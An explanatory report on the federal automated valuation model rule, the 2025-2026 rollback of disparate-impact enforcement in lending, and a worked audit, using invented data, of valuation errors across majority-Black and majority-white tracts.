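The agencies did not define "a high level of confidence" or set an error measure, maximum gap or sample size. They also did not require lenders to compare neighborhoods.

Suppose half of a model's errors in Black neighborhoods are +12% and half are −12%, while in white neighborhoods half are +5% and half are −5%. One lender compares mean signed errors and finds no gap, because both means are zero. Another measures the share of valuations within 10% of the sale price and finds that it is 100% in white neighborhoods and zero in Black ones. The rule's text gives no basis for rejecting the first lender's test.

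Most commenters supported this flexibility. The agencies argued that lenders differ in size and risk, and that detailed requirements would soon be outdated as the technology changed. One commenter said there was no consensus on how to evaluate AVMs for fair lending. This lack of consensus, also evident in the conflicting studies, is a good reason not to impose a single error measure, but a weaker reason not to require any comparison between neighborhoods. A lender may prefer a test that is unlikely to find a gap, because a documented gap could become evidence against it in court.

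Two commenters proposed a compromise that would standardize some tests and reports and leave the rest to each lender. Another objected that borrowers deserve the same protection whether their lender is large or small. The agencies replied that uniformity could interfere with appropriate uses of AVMs.

Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Finalize Automated Valuation Model Rule* (2024) criticized the regulators for giving lenders no guidance on making sure AVMs comply with fair-lending law.

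### Lenders' objections

Many lenders buy their AVMs and can't see the data or methods inside them. Several commenters argued that the duty to prevent discrimination should therefore fall on vendors. The Office of Advocacy, an independent office within the Small Business Administration, added that small lenders lack the bargaining power to make vendors cooperate. The agencies replied that the statute applies to lenders and issuers, and that lenders should be able to get help from vendors, as they do with other rules. They also said lenders remain responsible for a vendor's compliance with the law.

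One commenter supported the agencies' view, reporting that vendors already answer detailed questionnaires from lenders once or twice a year. A lender can also compare a model's valuations with sale prices without knowing how the model works. But it would need the vendor's help to find out which input causes a gap, or whether a fairer version would be equally accurate.

Small lenders also said they make too few loans for a meaningful statistical test. The CFPB conceded that detecting discrimination "may not be feasible" for them. It suggested that they instead control how their staff use AVMs, and choose vendors that have tested for discrimination.

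Other commenters said that the fifth standard duplicated existing law. The agencies agreed that the law already applied, but wanted to make lenders more aware of it and to require specific controls. They also said that existing guidance covered much of what lenders needed to know. The FDIC partly contradicted this in its cost analysis, where it said that it had never issued guidance directly addressing discrimination law in banks' AVM procedures, and that some small banks may not have fully included that law in theirs.

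The FDIC was more confident about the other four standards because examiners had flagged a problem with AVMs in only 44 of nearly 22,000 examination reports from June 2011 to June 2021. But its experts believed at most about 10% of its banks used AVMs for the decisions the rule covers. If so, the 44 reports are about 2% of examinations at banks that used them, not the 0.2% the FDIC gave.

### Whether the cost could drive lenders back to appraisals

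Some commenters predicted that small banks would give up AVMs and order appraisals instead, making loans slower and more expensive, especially in rural areas. Two said documented cases of bias in AVMs were uncommon. One of them warned that discouraging AVMs could bring back the subjective bias of appraisers. The CFPB did not expect the rule to make AVMs less available.

The agencies' estimates of the cost to a small lender vary widely.

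| Regulator | Hours in the first year | Cost in the first year | Cost in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCUA | Up to 33 | Up to about $1,100 | The same |
| FDIC | 120 | $11,958 | $3,683 |
| Federal Reserve | 160 | $18,698 | Expected to be small |
| OCC | 180 | $23,040 | Not given separately |
| CFPB | 194 | $23,000 | $7,667 |

Part of the difference comes from wages. The NCUA figure uses average pay at small credit unions, $33 an hour, while the OCC assumed $128 an hour for bank staff.

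These estimates mostly cover writing procedures, training staff and checking compliance. The CFPB included no cost for statisticians because it expected vendors to provide that service. One commenter thought rigorous testing would take 100 to 400 hours a year, including building a database and running regressions. Another estimated 320 to 480 hours. The agencies' figures may be reasonable for a lender that relies on its vendor's tests, but they are probably too low for one that does its own.

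Even the lower costs could lead a very small lender to choose appraisals over AVMs. By the CFPB's estimate, a lender that uses AVMs for 60 loans a year would spend $383 a loan in the first year and $128 a loan after that. Since borrowers usually pay for appraisals, the lender might save money by ordering them, although its customers would pay more. At 600 loans a year, the first-year cost falls to $38 a loan, which is unlikely to make a lender stop using AVMs.

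If some small lenders returned to appraisals, the main harm would probably be the cost and delay, since Fannie Mae found little difference between the typical appraisal of a Black owner's home and the model's estimate of its value.

### Requests for standards, data and an independent tester

Several commenters asked for more guidance on the fifth standard, including a clear measure of bias, a list of warning signs, and advice on how to test for disparate impact and compare a model with less discriminatory alternatives. The agencies issued no further guidance with the rule and told lenders to consult existing guidance. The CFPB left open the possibility of issuing more if lenders needed it.

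One commenter asked the agencies to release loan-level records from the Uniform Appraisal Dataset, the federal collection of appraisals from which FHFA publishes aggregate statistics. Outsiders could use these records to compare AVMs with appraisals of the same homes and look for less discriminatory alternatives. The agencies did not commit to releasing them.

Several commenters also wanted an independent nonprofit to test AVMs for accuracy and racial bias, and an organization to set common standards for AVMs, like the one that sets standards for appraisers. One opponent replied that the industry already had fair and inexpensive tests. The agencies said both bodies could be useful and lenders were free to work with them, but did not set up either one.

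Independent testing would solve several of the small lenders' problems. One organization could test each model on thousands of sales and report the same error measures for all of them, so that lenders could compare vendors. The organization would still need vendors to submit their models. A legal safe harbor for lenders that used certified models would have given vendors a strong reason to do so, but the agencies said the statute did not provide for one.

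### Weaker guidance since April 2026

The existing guidance that the agencies recommended has since become less extensive. Part of it was model-risk guidance from 2011, which explained how banks should validate and test models of all kinds. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the withdrawn documents, including the 2011 guidance and the OCC's handbook on model risk. The list does not include the 2010 appraisal guidelines, which have an appendix on AVMs.

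The FDIC said of the revised model risk management guidance that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism" (RegReport, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). The guidance applies to every institution the FDIC supervises, but the agency expects it to be most relevant to those with more than $30 billion in assets (FDIC, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026).

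The AVM rule is a regulation and remains binding, so a bank with no controls over its AVM violates it. But examiners now have less basis for telling a bank that its testing is inadequate. The change also leaves small banks, which had asked for the most help, with guidance written mainly for much larger banks.

### How a small lender might comply

Suppose a community bank makes 60 home equity loans a year using one vendor's AVM, and eight of the homes are in majority-Black tracts. Eight valuations are too few for a statistical test, and none of these homes sold recently, so the bank has no sale prices to compare the valuations with. The vendor can test the same model on thousands of recent sales in the area.

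The agencies say in the Federal Register that a lender doesn't necessarily have to repeat a vendor's tests, but shouldn't rely solely on the vendor's assurances. It needs a suitable way to judge whether the testing is good enough. A bank that makes home equity loans could ask the vendor for results from the bank's own market, with separate error figures for Black, Latino and white neighborhoods and a count of the homes the model could not value. Because home equity borrowers' homes are usually not for sale, the tests should use valuations made before the test homes were listed.

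Vendors offer some of this already. Cotality (2025), which sells AVMs, says it tests its model blind on sales outside the data used to build it and gives lenders figures to support compliance. Blind testing is good evidence of overall accuracy, but the bank would also need to see the results by neighborhood. The bank should read the figures themselves, because a vendor's summary can leave out the least favorable ones, as Veros's did in Chicago.

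The bank has more control over its own staff. Suppose the AVM values two homes at $270,000 each and both owners object that their home is worth $300,000. If a loan officer orders a second valuation for the white owner but not for the Black owner, the bank has treated them differently, however accurate the model is. A written policy can set out who qualifies for a second valuation and which figure the bank will then use. It can also stop an officer who earns commission from trying several AVMs and picking the highest value.

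The policy would probably also set a minimum confidence score, below which the bank orders an appraisal. If scores tend to be lower in Black neighborhoods, more owners there will have to pay for an appraisal and wait for it. The bank should record how often low scores lead to appraisals, and where.

For the random reviews, an employee who doesn't make loans could check five files each quarter. The reviewer would confirm that the AVM had the right address and floor area, that the bank used the value it received, and that the loan officer followed the policy. If a home has since sold or had an appraisal, the reviewer could compare the AVM's value with the sale price or appraised value. The bank would keep the results for its examiners, train new staff, and look at the vendor's latest tests once a year.

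If the vendor refuses to provide errors by neighborhood, the bank could switch to another vendor or share the cost of an independent test with other small lenders. It could also keep the model and file the vendor's general accuracy report, which might still satisfy an examiner because the rule doesn't specifically require results by neighborhood.

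## How discrimination law changed in 2025 and 2026

The AVM rule's nondiscrimination factor refers to "applicable" laws, so its requirements change when those laws change. Since April 2025, federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact, the kind of discrimination claim best suited to challenging a computer model.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. A bank does this if it marks down a house because the neighbors are Black. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice has an unequal effect without justification, whatever the intent. A bank that runs the same AVM on every house could be liable for disparate impact if the model's errors reduce how much owners in Black neighborhoods can borrow and the bank has no good reason for using that model.

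The change began with Executive Order 14281, which President Trump issued on April 23, 2025. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to review their rules. An executive order can't amend a statute, so the agencies have changed regulations, guidance and enforcement instead.

### The two federal acts

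The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to valuations because it prohibits discrimination against an applicant in any aspect of a credit transaction. Under the official commentary to Regulation B, the CFPB's regulation under the act, a creditor also may not discriminate "because of the race of other residents in the neighborhood" where the collateral is, according to the text in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Redlining Part 1 topic 3* (2022). A white owner in a mostly Black neighborhood could therefore have a claim.

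The 2026 amendments did not change that comment. It belongs to the definition of a "prohibited basis", and the amending rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lists each part of the commentary that changed. The only definition on the list is the one for credit-scoring systems. But the neighborhood comment is now less useful to borrowers, because the CFPB no longer accepts that a creditor can violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act without intending to discriminate.

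The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in home loans. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that these loans include home equity credit lines and second mortgages. The act also covers home appraisals, although an exemption allows appraisers to consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics.

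The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act overlap almost completely for claims about race and AVMs, because the loans are secured by homes. A borrower who can no longer bring a disparate-impact claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act can usually bring the same claim under the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB's change matters more for car loans and credit cards, which the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover.

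### Why the CFPB dropped disparate impact

Regulation B had recognized disparate-impact claims since 1977 under the "effects test". The CFPB proposed removing the test in November 2025 and published the final rule on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21, and the regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the test.

The CFPB's main argument is based on the wording of the statutes. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment law and the Fair Housing Act, which both contain phrases about results. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit act only prohibits discriminating "on the basis of" race, which the CFPB interprets as referring to the creditor's reasons. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act allows disparate-impact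 claims.

The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on reports by congressional committees. In 1976 a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices as well as the creditor's motives. The CFPB decided that the reports did not outweigh the statute's text.

The Fair Housing Act's section on home loans weakens that argument. It prohibits discrimination "because of" race and, like the credit act, has no phrase about results, yet the Supreme Court concluded in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB replies that the Court relied partly on the same section's exemption for appraisers. An appraiser who considers the quality of local schools is not acting because of race, and so would need an exemption only if the law also prohibited some unintended effects. The credit act has no comparable exemption, which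 is a real difference, but the two prohibitions are similar enough that a court could easily reject the CFPB's conclusion.

The agency also argued that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to consider race when they design policies, which the act is meant to prevent and the Constitution may forbid. It said the liability could also burden developers and users of AI models that might expand access to credit.

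### Opposition and the lawsuit

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Many opponents argued that disparate impact is especially important for automated models, where intent is hard to prove. Others pointed out that a court setting punitive damages under the credit act must consider how far the violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answered that this language might distinguish only between degrees of intent.

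Opponents also cited decades of agreement among regulators and courts, but they overstated the agreement among courts. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found, without analyzing the act's text, that it allows disparate-impact claims, and two others have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds.

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., in May 2026 to have the rule struck down. According to NCLC, the complaint alleges that the rule conflicts with the act, that the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, and that the agency's acting director had no authority to issue it. The suit did not seek a temporary order, so it did not stop the rule from taking effect in July.

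Even if the rule stands, it doesn't bind judges, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts must interpret statutes for themselves. A borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the credit act but has to persuade the court that the CFPB is wrong. The lender would also have a defense under Section 706(e) of the act, which protects creditors who relied in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later finds the rule invalid.

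The change in enforcement is more immediate. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Cooley, another law firm, reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that the OCC, which supervises national banks, has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair-lending examinations. Examiners are therefore much less likely to ask a bank whether its AVM has larger errors in Black neighborhoods.

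### The housing department's two proposals

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which administers the Fair Housing Act, issued its disparate-impact regulation in 2013. The first Trump administration rewrote it in 2020, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the new version before it took effect, and HUD reinstated the 2013 version in 2023. On January 14, 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to remove the regulation and leave questions of disparate impact to the courts.

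HUD makes a more modest argument than the CFPB. It does not dispute that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court has ruled that it does, but it argues that the regulation no longer provides much certainty, since case law keeps developing and courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations. HUD justified a short comment period by saying that the proposal "does not change any requirements or affect any rights or obligations".

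Another of HUD's reasons is weaker. The department says its rules presume discrimination whenever outcomes differ between groups, but by its own account of the regulation, a practice with an unequal effect can still be lawful if the defendant has a sufficient justification.

In a supplement published on August 10, HUD (2026) proposed to remove disparate impact from a separate set of regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers organizations that receive federal money. The Department of Justice had made the same change to its own Title VI regulations in December 2025. HUD's change would affect, for example, a city that uses a HUD grant to make home repair loans and sets their size with an AVM. It would have little effect on ordinary mortgage lenders, because Title VI does not treat federal insurance or guarantees as financial assistance. It would not change private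 plaintiffs' right to sue, because the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that they can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination.

Comments on the supplement closed in October. HUD does not appear to have finalized either proposal by early December 2026, so its disparate-impact regulation under the Fair Housing Act remains in force.

### Claims under the 2015 decision and state law

If HUD removes its regulation, borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015 in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, and only the Court or Congress can change that.

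The decision also limits these claims. A plaintiff can't win with a statistical gap alone and has to identify a policy that caused it. The lender can then defend the policy by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose. Under HUD's current regulation, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve that purpose. Without the regulation, courts would have to decide who must prove what at each stage, and they might disagree.

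State laws are a second route. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong protections. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. In May 2026, Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law. NFHA (2026) reported that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance on September 17 saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in housing and lending.

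A lender that operates in several states may therefore find it simpler to keep testing for disparate impact everywhere. The AVM rule is another reason to test, because it requires a lender's controls to be designed to comply with "applicable" law. As long as the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, controls that ignore unintended effects probably don't meet that requirement.

Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using statistical estimates of applicants' race to check their own compliance. The agency declined to address this in the regulation, partly because it has no authority over the other laws that require such checks. The new text does not prohibit these checks.

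### The end of the task force and the gap in appraisal data

The federal task force on appraisal bias has also ended. It coordinated agencies and could not create or remove a legal claim, so the AVM rule and the Fair Housing Act apply as before. But no federal body now works mainly on appraisal bias.

FHFA's annual appraisal statistics stop at 2023, so they can't show how the 2025 change in federal policy affected low appraisals. Section 704 of the housing act of July 2026 requires a study of appraisal data, but a study alone does not give the public new records.

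This matters in court because a disparate-impact claim depends on statistics. Once a lawsuit is under way, the plaintiff can demand the lender's valuations. To get that far, the plaintiff must describe a plausible gap, and a single homeowner knows about only one valuation. Home equity borrowers may not know even that, since the CFPB's 2026 rule did not extend the right to a copy of the valuation to cover second-lien loans.

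Releasing individual appraisal records would help researchers more than it would help plaintiffs in AVM cases, because the records contain appraisers' opinions rather than estimates from lenders' models. To test an AVM, an outsider would also need its valuations of the same homes.

### A model that undervalues homes without using race

Suppose a bank makes home equity loans using one vendor's AVM, which has no information about race. Its valuations average 6% below later sale prices in majority-Black tracts and 1% below in majority-white ones. The bank lets total debt reach 80% of the valuation. With these average errors, an owner who owes $200,000 on a $300,000 home can borrow another $25,600 in a majority-Black tract and another $37,600 in a majority-white one.

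| Claim | Does it remain? | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment under either federal act | Yes | Someone chose the model, an input or a policy because of race |
| Disparate impact under the credit act | Only if a court rejects the CFPB's interpretation | A gap in valuations that the bank's policy caused |
| Disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act | Yes | A gap that the bank's policy caused and, if the bank can justify the policy, a less discriminatory alternative |
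| Disparate impact under state law | In some states | Varies by state |
| Violation of the AVM rule | Yes, but mainly for regulators to pursue | Missing or inadequate controls |

A disparate-treatment claim would probably fail on these facts. The plaintiff would need something like an email in which the vendor chose an input because it lowered values in Black areas, or files showing that the bank rechecked low valuations only for homes in white tracts. Keeping the model after learning about the gap would look bad for the bank, but wouldn't by itself show that the bank wanted the gap.

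Location is statistically a proxy for race, but that would not be enough to establish a violation either. Under the CFPB's new commentary, using a proxy violates the credit act only if someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected characteristic.

The plaintiff has a better chance under the Fair Housing Act and could challenge the bank's policy of lending on this AVM's valuation without a second check. The evidence would be signed errors for many homes in both kinds of tract, and loan records showing that the low valuations led to smaller loans. The bank would reply that the model is fast, cheap and accurate overall. The plaintiff could then point to an equally accurate competing model with a gap of 2 points instead of 5, or propose that the bank order an appraisal whenever the AVM's confidence score is low.

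The claim would be much weaker if the model predicted sale prices equally well in both kinds of tract, and homes in Black tracts sold for less because some buyers avoid them. The bank could answer that it can recover only what a house will sell for. A court would probably accept that as a legitimate reason, even if past discrimination had lowered the price.

The Urban Institute found larger errors without systematic undervaluation. A plaintiff would have a harder case with that pattern than with the bank's 5-point gap, because some owners in Black tracts would get smaller loans than they should and others would get larger ones. The plaintiff would do better to compare how often the model undervalues homes by at least 10%, since larger errors in both directions usually mean that more homes are seriously undervalued.

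A vendor sued under the Fair Housing Act could also claim the Act's exemption for appraisers, arguing that its model considers only factors other than race. The plaintiff could answer that an AVM is not an appraisal, a distinction also found in federal banking rules. The bank has a weaker claim to the exemption because its business is lending, not furnishing appraisals.

If the bank closed the gap by adding 5% to every valuation in a majority-Black tract, it would be using the race of the neighbors to set loan terms, and an owner in a white tract could sue for disparate treatment. The CFPB and HUD say disparate-impact law encourages this kind of racial balancing. The bank could instead ask the vendor for better data on the condition of homes and use it everywhere. If that reduced the errors in Black tracts without increasing them in white ones, no borrower would get a worse valuation because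 of race.

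## An audit by neighborhood composition, step by step

A lender checking its own AVM and a borrower challenging one in court both need a comparison of the model's errors across neighborhoods. The mortgage industry has not agreed on how to make that comparison. MISMO, the industry's standards body, expected in May 2025 to release standards for accuracy and fairness testing later that year (MISMO, 2025), but it had apparently not done so by early December 2026.

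The audit below uses invented data for one vendor's model in one metropolitan area. For simplicity, every census tract there has either a Black or a white majority. A real audit would repeat each comparison for Latino, Asian and mixed tracts.

### Collecting valuations before homes go on the market

The auditor wants to know how accurate the model is for owners seeking home equity loans, whose homes are usually not for sale, so the valuations must date from before there was an asking price. Nobody knows in advance which owners will sell, so the auditor has the vendor value every detached house in the area on the first of each month for a year. The auditor saves each value with its confidence score and the model's version number. When a house sells, the auditor uses the last value saved before the owner listed it.

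Suppose the model values a house at $232,000 on March 1. The owner lists it on March 20 and sells it in June for $250,000. The signed error is −7.2%.

HouseCanary's *Standards for Automated Property Valuation* recommends a similar test, limited to homes with no listing or sale in the previous five years. This limit makes the test homes more like those of long-term owners but shrinks the sample. HouseCanary recommends a separate test just before the sale, when the model can use the asking price, to measure accuracy for purchase loans.

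An auditor who can't wait a year could use the method of AVMetrics, a company that tests AVMs for lenders. Kennedy (2023), its chief executive, describes sending vendors a list of homes that have just sold, without the prices. The vendors have 48 hours to return their values, and AVMetrics checks that no model had access to the recent sale. Models could still anchor on the asking prices, because the homes have already been on the market, so AVMetrics has added a version of the test that prevents this. In June 2025 Veros published a comparison of tests based on purchases, refinance appraisals and values from before listing, and warned that some current methods misrepresent real-world accuracy. An audit should therefore state which kind of test it used.

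A valuation made before a home is listed can be out of date by the time the home sells. If prices rise by 3% in Black tracts and 1% in white ones between the valuation and the sale, a perfectly accurate model will seem to undervalue homes by about 2 percentage points more in the Black tracts. The auditor corrects for this by updating each value with a price index for the local district. Renovations during this period cause a similar problem. Building permits identify some of the renovated homes, and the auditor can check whether leaving them out changes the results.

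### Matching sales and recording missing values

The auditor keeps only arm's-length sales, in which the buyer and seller are unrelated and neither is forced into the deal. County records supply most of the prices. But more than 15 states do not require a sale price in the public record, according to HouseCanary. In those states, the auditor has to rely on agents' listing databases, which miss private sales.

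Each address then gets the racial composition of its census tract from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The invented audit ends up with these homes:

| | Majority-Black tracts | Majority-white tracts |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sales | 1,750 | 5,500 |
| Foreclosures, family transfers and duplicates | 350 | 500 |
| Arm's-length sales | 1,400 | 5,000 |
| Homes the model did not value | 200 | 200 |
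| Sales with a valuation | 1,200 | 4,800 |

The model gave no value for 14% of homes in the Black tracts and 4% in the white tracts. The auditor should report this gap as a separate finding. Brown and Engler note that lending models are less likely to produce a value when good data are scarce, so the homes without values are probably harder to value than the rest.

Excluding foreclosures is standard practice, but here it removes 20% of sales in Black tracts and 9% in white ones. The auditor should report those shares and check whether the results change when foreclosures are included.

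### How many sales are enough

Before collecting anything, the auditor decides how small a gap the audit should be able to detect. Suppose a difference of 2 percentage points in mean signed error would matter to borrowers, and a trial run suggests that errors have a standard deviation of 12 points. The number of sales needed in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 12² ÷ 2² = about 565

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, with a 5% risk of finding a gap where none exists. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, the chance of detecting a real gap of 2 points. Detecting a 1-point gap would take four times as many sales.

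This formula assumes that each sale provides independent evidence. Houses in the same tract tend to have similar errors, because the model relies on many of the same past sales to value them. If there are ten sales per tract and the correlation between errors within a tract is 0.1, the auditor multiplies the sample by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

The requirement rises to about 1,070 sales per group, from 107 tracts. The invented audit meets it, with 1,200 sales in 120 majority-Black tracts.

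Adding sales from the same tracts raises power less than adding tracts does. With 50 sales per tract, the multiplier is 5.9, so the auditor needs about 3,330 sales from 67 tracts to get the same power.

Comparing rates of large errors also requires bigger samples because these errors are less common. To distinguish a 5% rate from an 8% rate, the auditor needs about 1,060 sales per group, even before allowing for similar errors within tracts. Kennedy suggests that 200 to 300 recent sales give a reliable estimate of the share of valuations within 10% of the sale price in an area. That is enough for a rough picture, but if the true share is 56%, the margin of error with 250 independent sales is about 6 points either way, so the sample could easily miss a modest racial gap.

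### Pooling across lenders

A small bank can't do this with its own loans. The community bank in the earlier example makes eight loans a year in majority-Black tracts, so it would need 134 years to make 1,070, and even then most of those homes would not have sold.

Lenders that use the same model can share the cost of one test on public sales, and the AVM rule lets them use third parties for this. AVMetrics already sends vendors 750,000 to 1.2 million test properties each quarter. Adding the racial composition of each home's tract to that data would take little extra work.

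A separate test could pool the lenders' own loan files to examine what their staff did after receiving the model's value. For each loan, the lender would give an independent tester the model's value, the value it finally used and the reason for any change. The tester could then check whether owners in Black tracts were less likely to get a second valuation.

The tester must evaluate each model, and each new version of a model, separately. If one vendor's model undervalues homes in Black tracts by 4% and another's overvalues them by 4%, averaging the two gives a mean error of zero, which hides both errors.

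### Comparing errors by group

The invented model has the same mean signed error in both groups:

| | Majority-Black tracts | Majority-white tracts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | −1.0% | −1.0% |
| Mean absolute error | 11.8% | 6.4% |
| Within 10% of the sale price | 56% | 78% |
| Undervalued by more than 10% | 22% | 10% |
| Overvalued by more than 10% | 22% | 12% |

Owners in the Black tracts are more than twice as likely to receive a valuation that is over 10% too low. A lender that looked only at the first row would miss this and conclude that the model treats the neighborhoods alike, because high valuations balance the average. Those high valuations go to other owners, so they don't help the people whose loans are too small.

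If the auditor counts homes without a value as failures, the share within 10% falls to 48% in the Black tracts and 75% in the white ones, and the gap grows from 22 percentage points to 27.

Overall accuracy also hides the problem. HouseCanary proposes that at least 60% of valuations made before a home is listed should be within 10% of the sale price. The model reaches 74% across the whole area, so it would pass, but it would fail in the majority-Black tracts. HouseCanary does recommend a separate comparison by tract, using both 50% and 80% as cutoffs for assigning a tract to a group.

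The choice of cutoff can affect the result. In San Antonio, Almajed and colleagues found that the bias they measured changed with how they defined the groups. The auditor can avoid depending on one cutoff by dividing the tracts more finely. In the invented data, the mean absolute error is 6.2% where fewer than 20% of residents are Black, 7.4% between 20% and 50%, 10.2% between 50% and 80%, and 12.9% above 80%. The error rises from each group to the next, so the gap is not just a result of drawing the line at 50%.

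The Appraisal Foundation's *Industry Advisory Council Automated Valuation Model (AVM) Task Force Report* recommends testing for outlying valuations, statistical bias and statistical variance, which correspond roughly to large misses, mean signed error and the spread of errors. Kennedy, who chairs the task force, believes outliers do consumers the most harm and variance the least. That ranking is sensible for a single borrower, but a lender shouldn't treat variance as minor, because in the invented audit a wider spread of errors produces the additional large misses.

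### Checking the confidence scores

An audit should test the model's confidence scores as well as its values. This has become easier because vendors are starting to use the same scale. MISMO (2026) announced in April that its Common Confidence Score had reached the final stage of approval and that six companies had implemented it, including Clear Capital, Cotality and Veros. According to Veros, the score corresponds to the share of valuations within 10% of a home's market value. By that definition, about 85% of valuations with a score of 85 should be within 10%. Veros advises users to verify that each vendor's scores meet the definition.

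The auditor groups the invented valuations by score and counts how many were close enough:

| Average score | Valuations, Black tracts | Within 10% | Valuations, white tracts | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 400 | 72% | 3,000 | 84% |
| 70 | 800 | 48% | 1,800 | 68% |

The scores are about right in the white tracts and much too high in the Black tracts. A vendor that tests the whole area at once could easily miss this, because most of the sales are in white tracts.

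Suppose the lender accepts scores of 80 or more and orders an appraisal otherwise, so that all the homes in the first row pass and none in the second do. Counting owners of homes without a value, 71% of owners in Black tracts would need an appraisal, compared with 40% in white tracts. Among the valuations the lender accepts, 28% in Black tracts would be off by more than 10%, compared with 16% in white tracts. Raising the cutoff would reduce those errors but require appraisals for more owners in Black tracts.

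MISMO (2025) promotes the common score as a way to support compliance with fair-lending laws and the AVM rule. The score can do that only if someone checks it separately for each kind of neighborhood.

### Regressions with and without controls

A regression uses each tract's exact composition instead of sorting tracts into groups:

absolute error = starting level + gap × Black share of residents

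The share runs from 0 to 1, so the gap is the predicted difference between a tract with only Black residents and one with none. The auditor runs the same regression for signed error and for the chance of a large undervaluation. In the invented data, the gap in signed error is close to zero, and the gap in absolute error is 7.6 percentage points.

The auditor then adds controls one at a time. Sales density is the share of a tract's homes that sold in the past year.

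| Controls | Gap in absolute error | 95% confidence interval | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 points | 6.7 to 8.5 | How much less accurate are the valuations people receive in Black tracts? |
| Price | 5.1 | 3.9 to 6.3 | Is the model less accurate there than in equally cheap white tracts? |
| Price, condition and age | 3.8 | 2.5 to 5.1 | Is it less accurate for similar houses? |
| Price, condition, age and sales density | 1.1 | −0.6 to 2.8 | Is it less accurate for similar houses where equally many homes sell? |

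The auditor controls for price using the tract's median price from the two years before the audit. A home's own sale price would be a poor control because a home that sells cheaply by chance looks overvalued. Noisy prices distort tests of regressive valuation for the same reason.

A vendor that published only the last row could truthfully say it had found no statistically significant link between race and accuracy, even though owners in the Black tracts would still be receiving much worse valuations. The last row suggests that much of the gap comes from the model being less accurate where few homes sell.

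Controlling for a variable hides a racial gap in errors when the gap arises through that variable. Suppose a model is off by 12% in tracts where few homes sell and by 6% everywhere else, and that 80% of Black tracts and 10% of white tracts have few sales. The mean error is then 10.8% in Black tracts and 6.6% in white tracts, a gap of 4.2 points. If the auditor compares only tracts with similar sales density, the gap is zero, although the valuations are the same.

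Controls for price and condition can hide a gap in the same way. If more houses in Black tracts are in poor repair, controlling for condition removes the part of the gap that comes from the model's lack of data on repairs.

The version without controls is therefore the right one for judging how the model affects borrowers. The other versions help the vendor decide what to fix. A plaintiff who wants to show that low home prices alone can't explain the gap would also want the version that controls for price.

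How much the gap shrinks at each step doesn't measure how much each factor contributes, because the controls overlap. Cheap tracts often have older houses and fewer sales. If the auditor had added sales density first, it would probably have absorbed more of the gap and left less for price. If the condition data cover only exteriors, as in Urban's second test, the regression may also attribute the effect of poor interiors to race.

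### Similar errors across tracts, and false alarms

The earlier calculation allowed for similar errors within a tract, but errors can be similar across a much larger area. If investors renovate houses across a whole district and the model doesn't account for the renovations, its errors will be similar in every tract there.

Suppose the 120 majority-Black tracts form 12 districts, with 100 sales in each. If errors in the same district have a correlation of just 0.03, the multiplier is 1 + 99 × 0.03, or about 4. Detecting a 2-point gap would then take roughly 2,240 sales per group, nearly twice the 1,200 in the majority-Black tracts.

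A map of the errors will often reveal the problem. The auditor can then calculate the margin of error by bootstrapping, or drawing thousands of new samples from the data and measuring how much the gap varies among them. Each draw should select whole districts, because drawing individual sales would treat the sales as independent. With only 12 Black districts, even this margin is approximate, and the best solution is to add another metropolitan area.

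The risk of false alarms grows with the number of comparisons. Five error measures and four racial or ethnic groups make 20 tests. If the model had no gaps and the tests were independent, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level.

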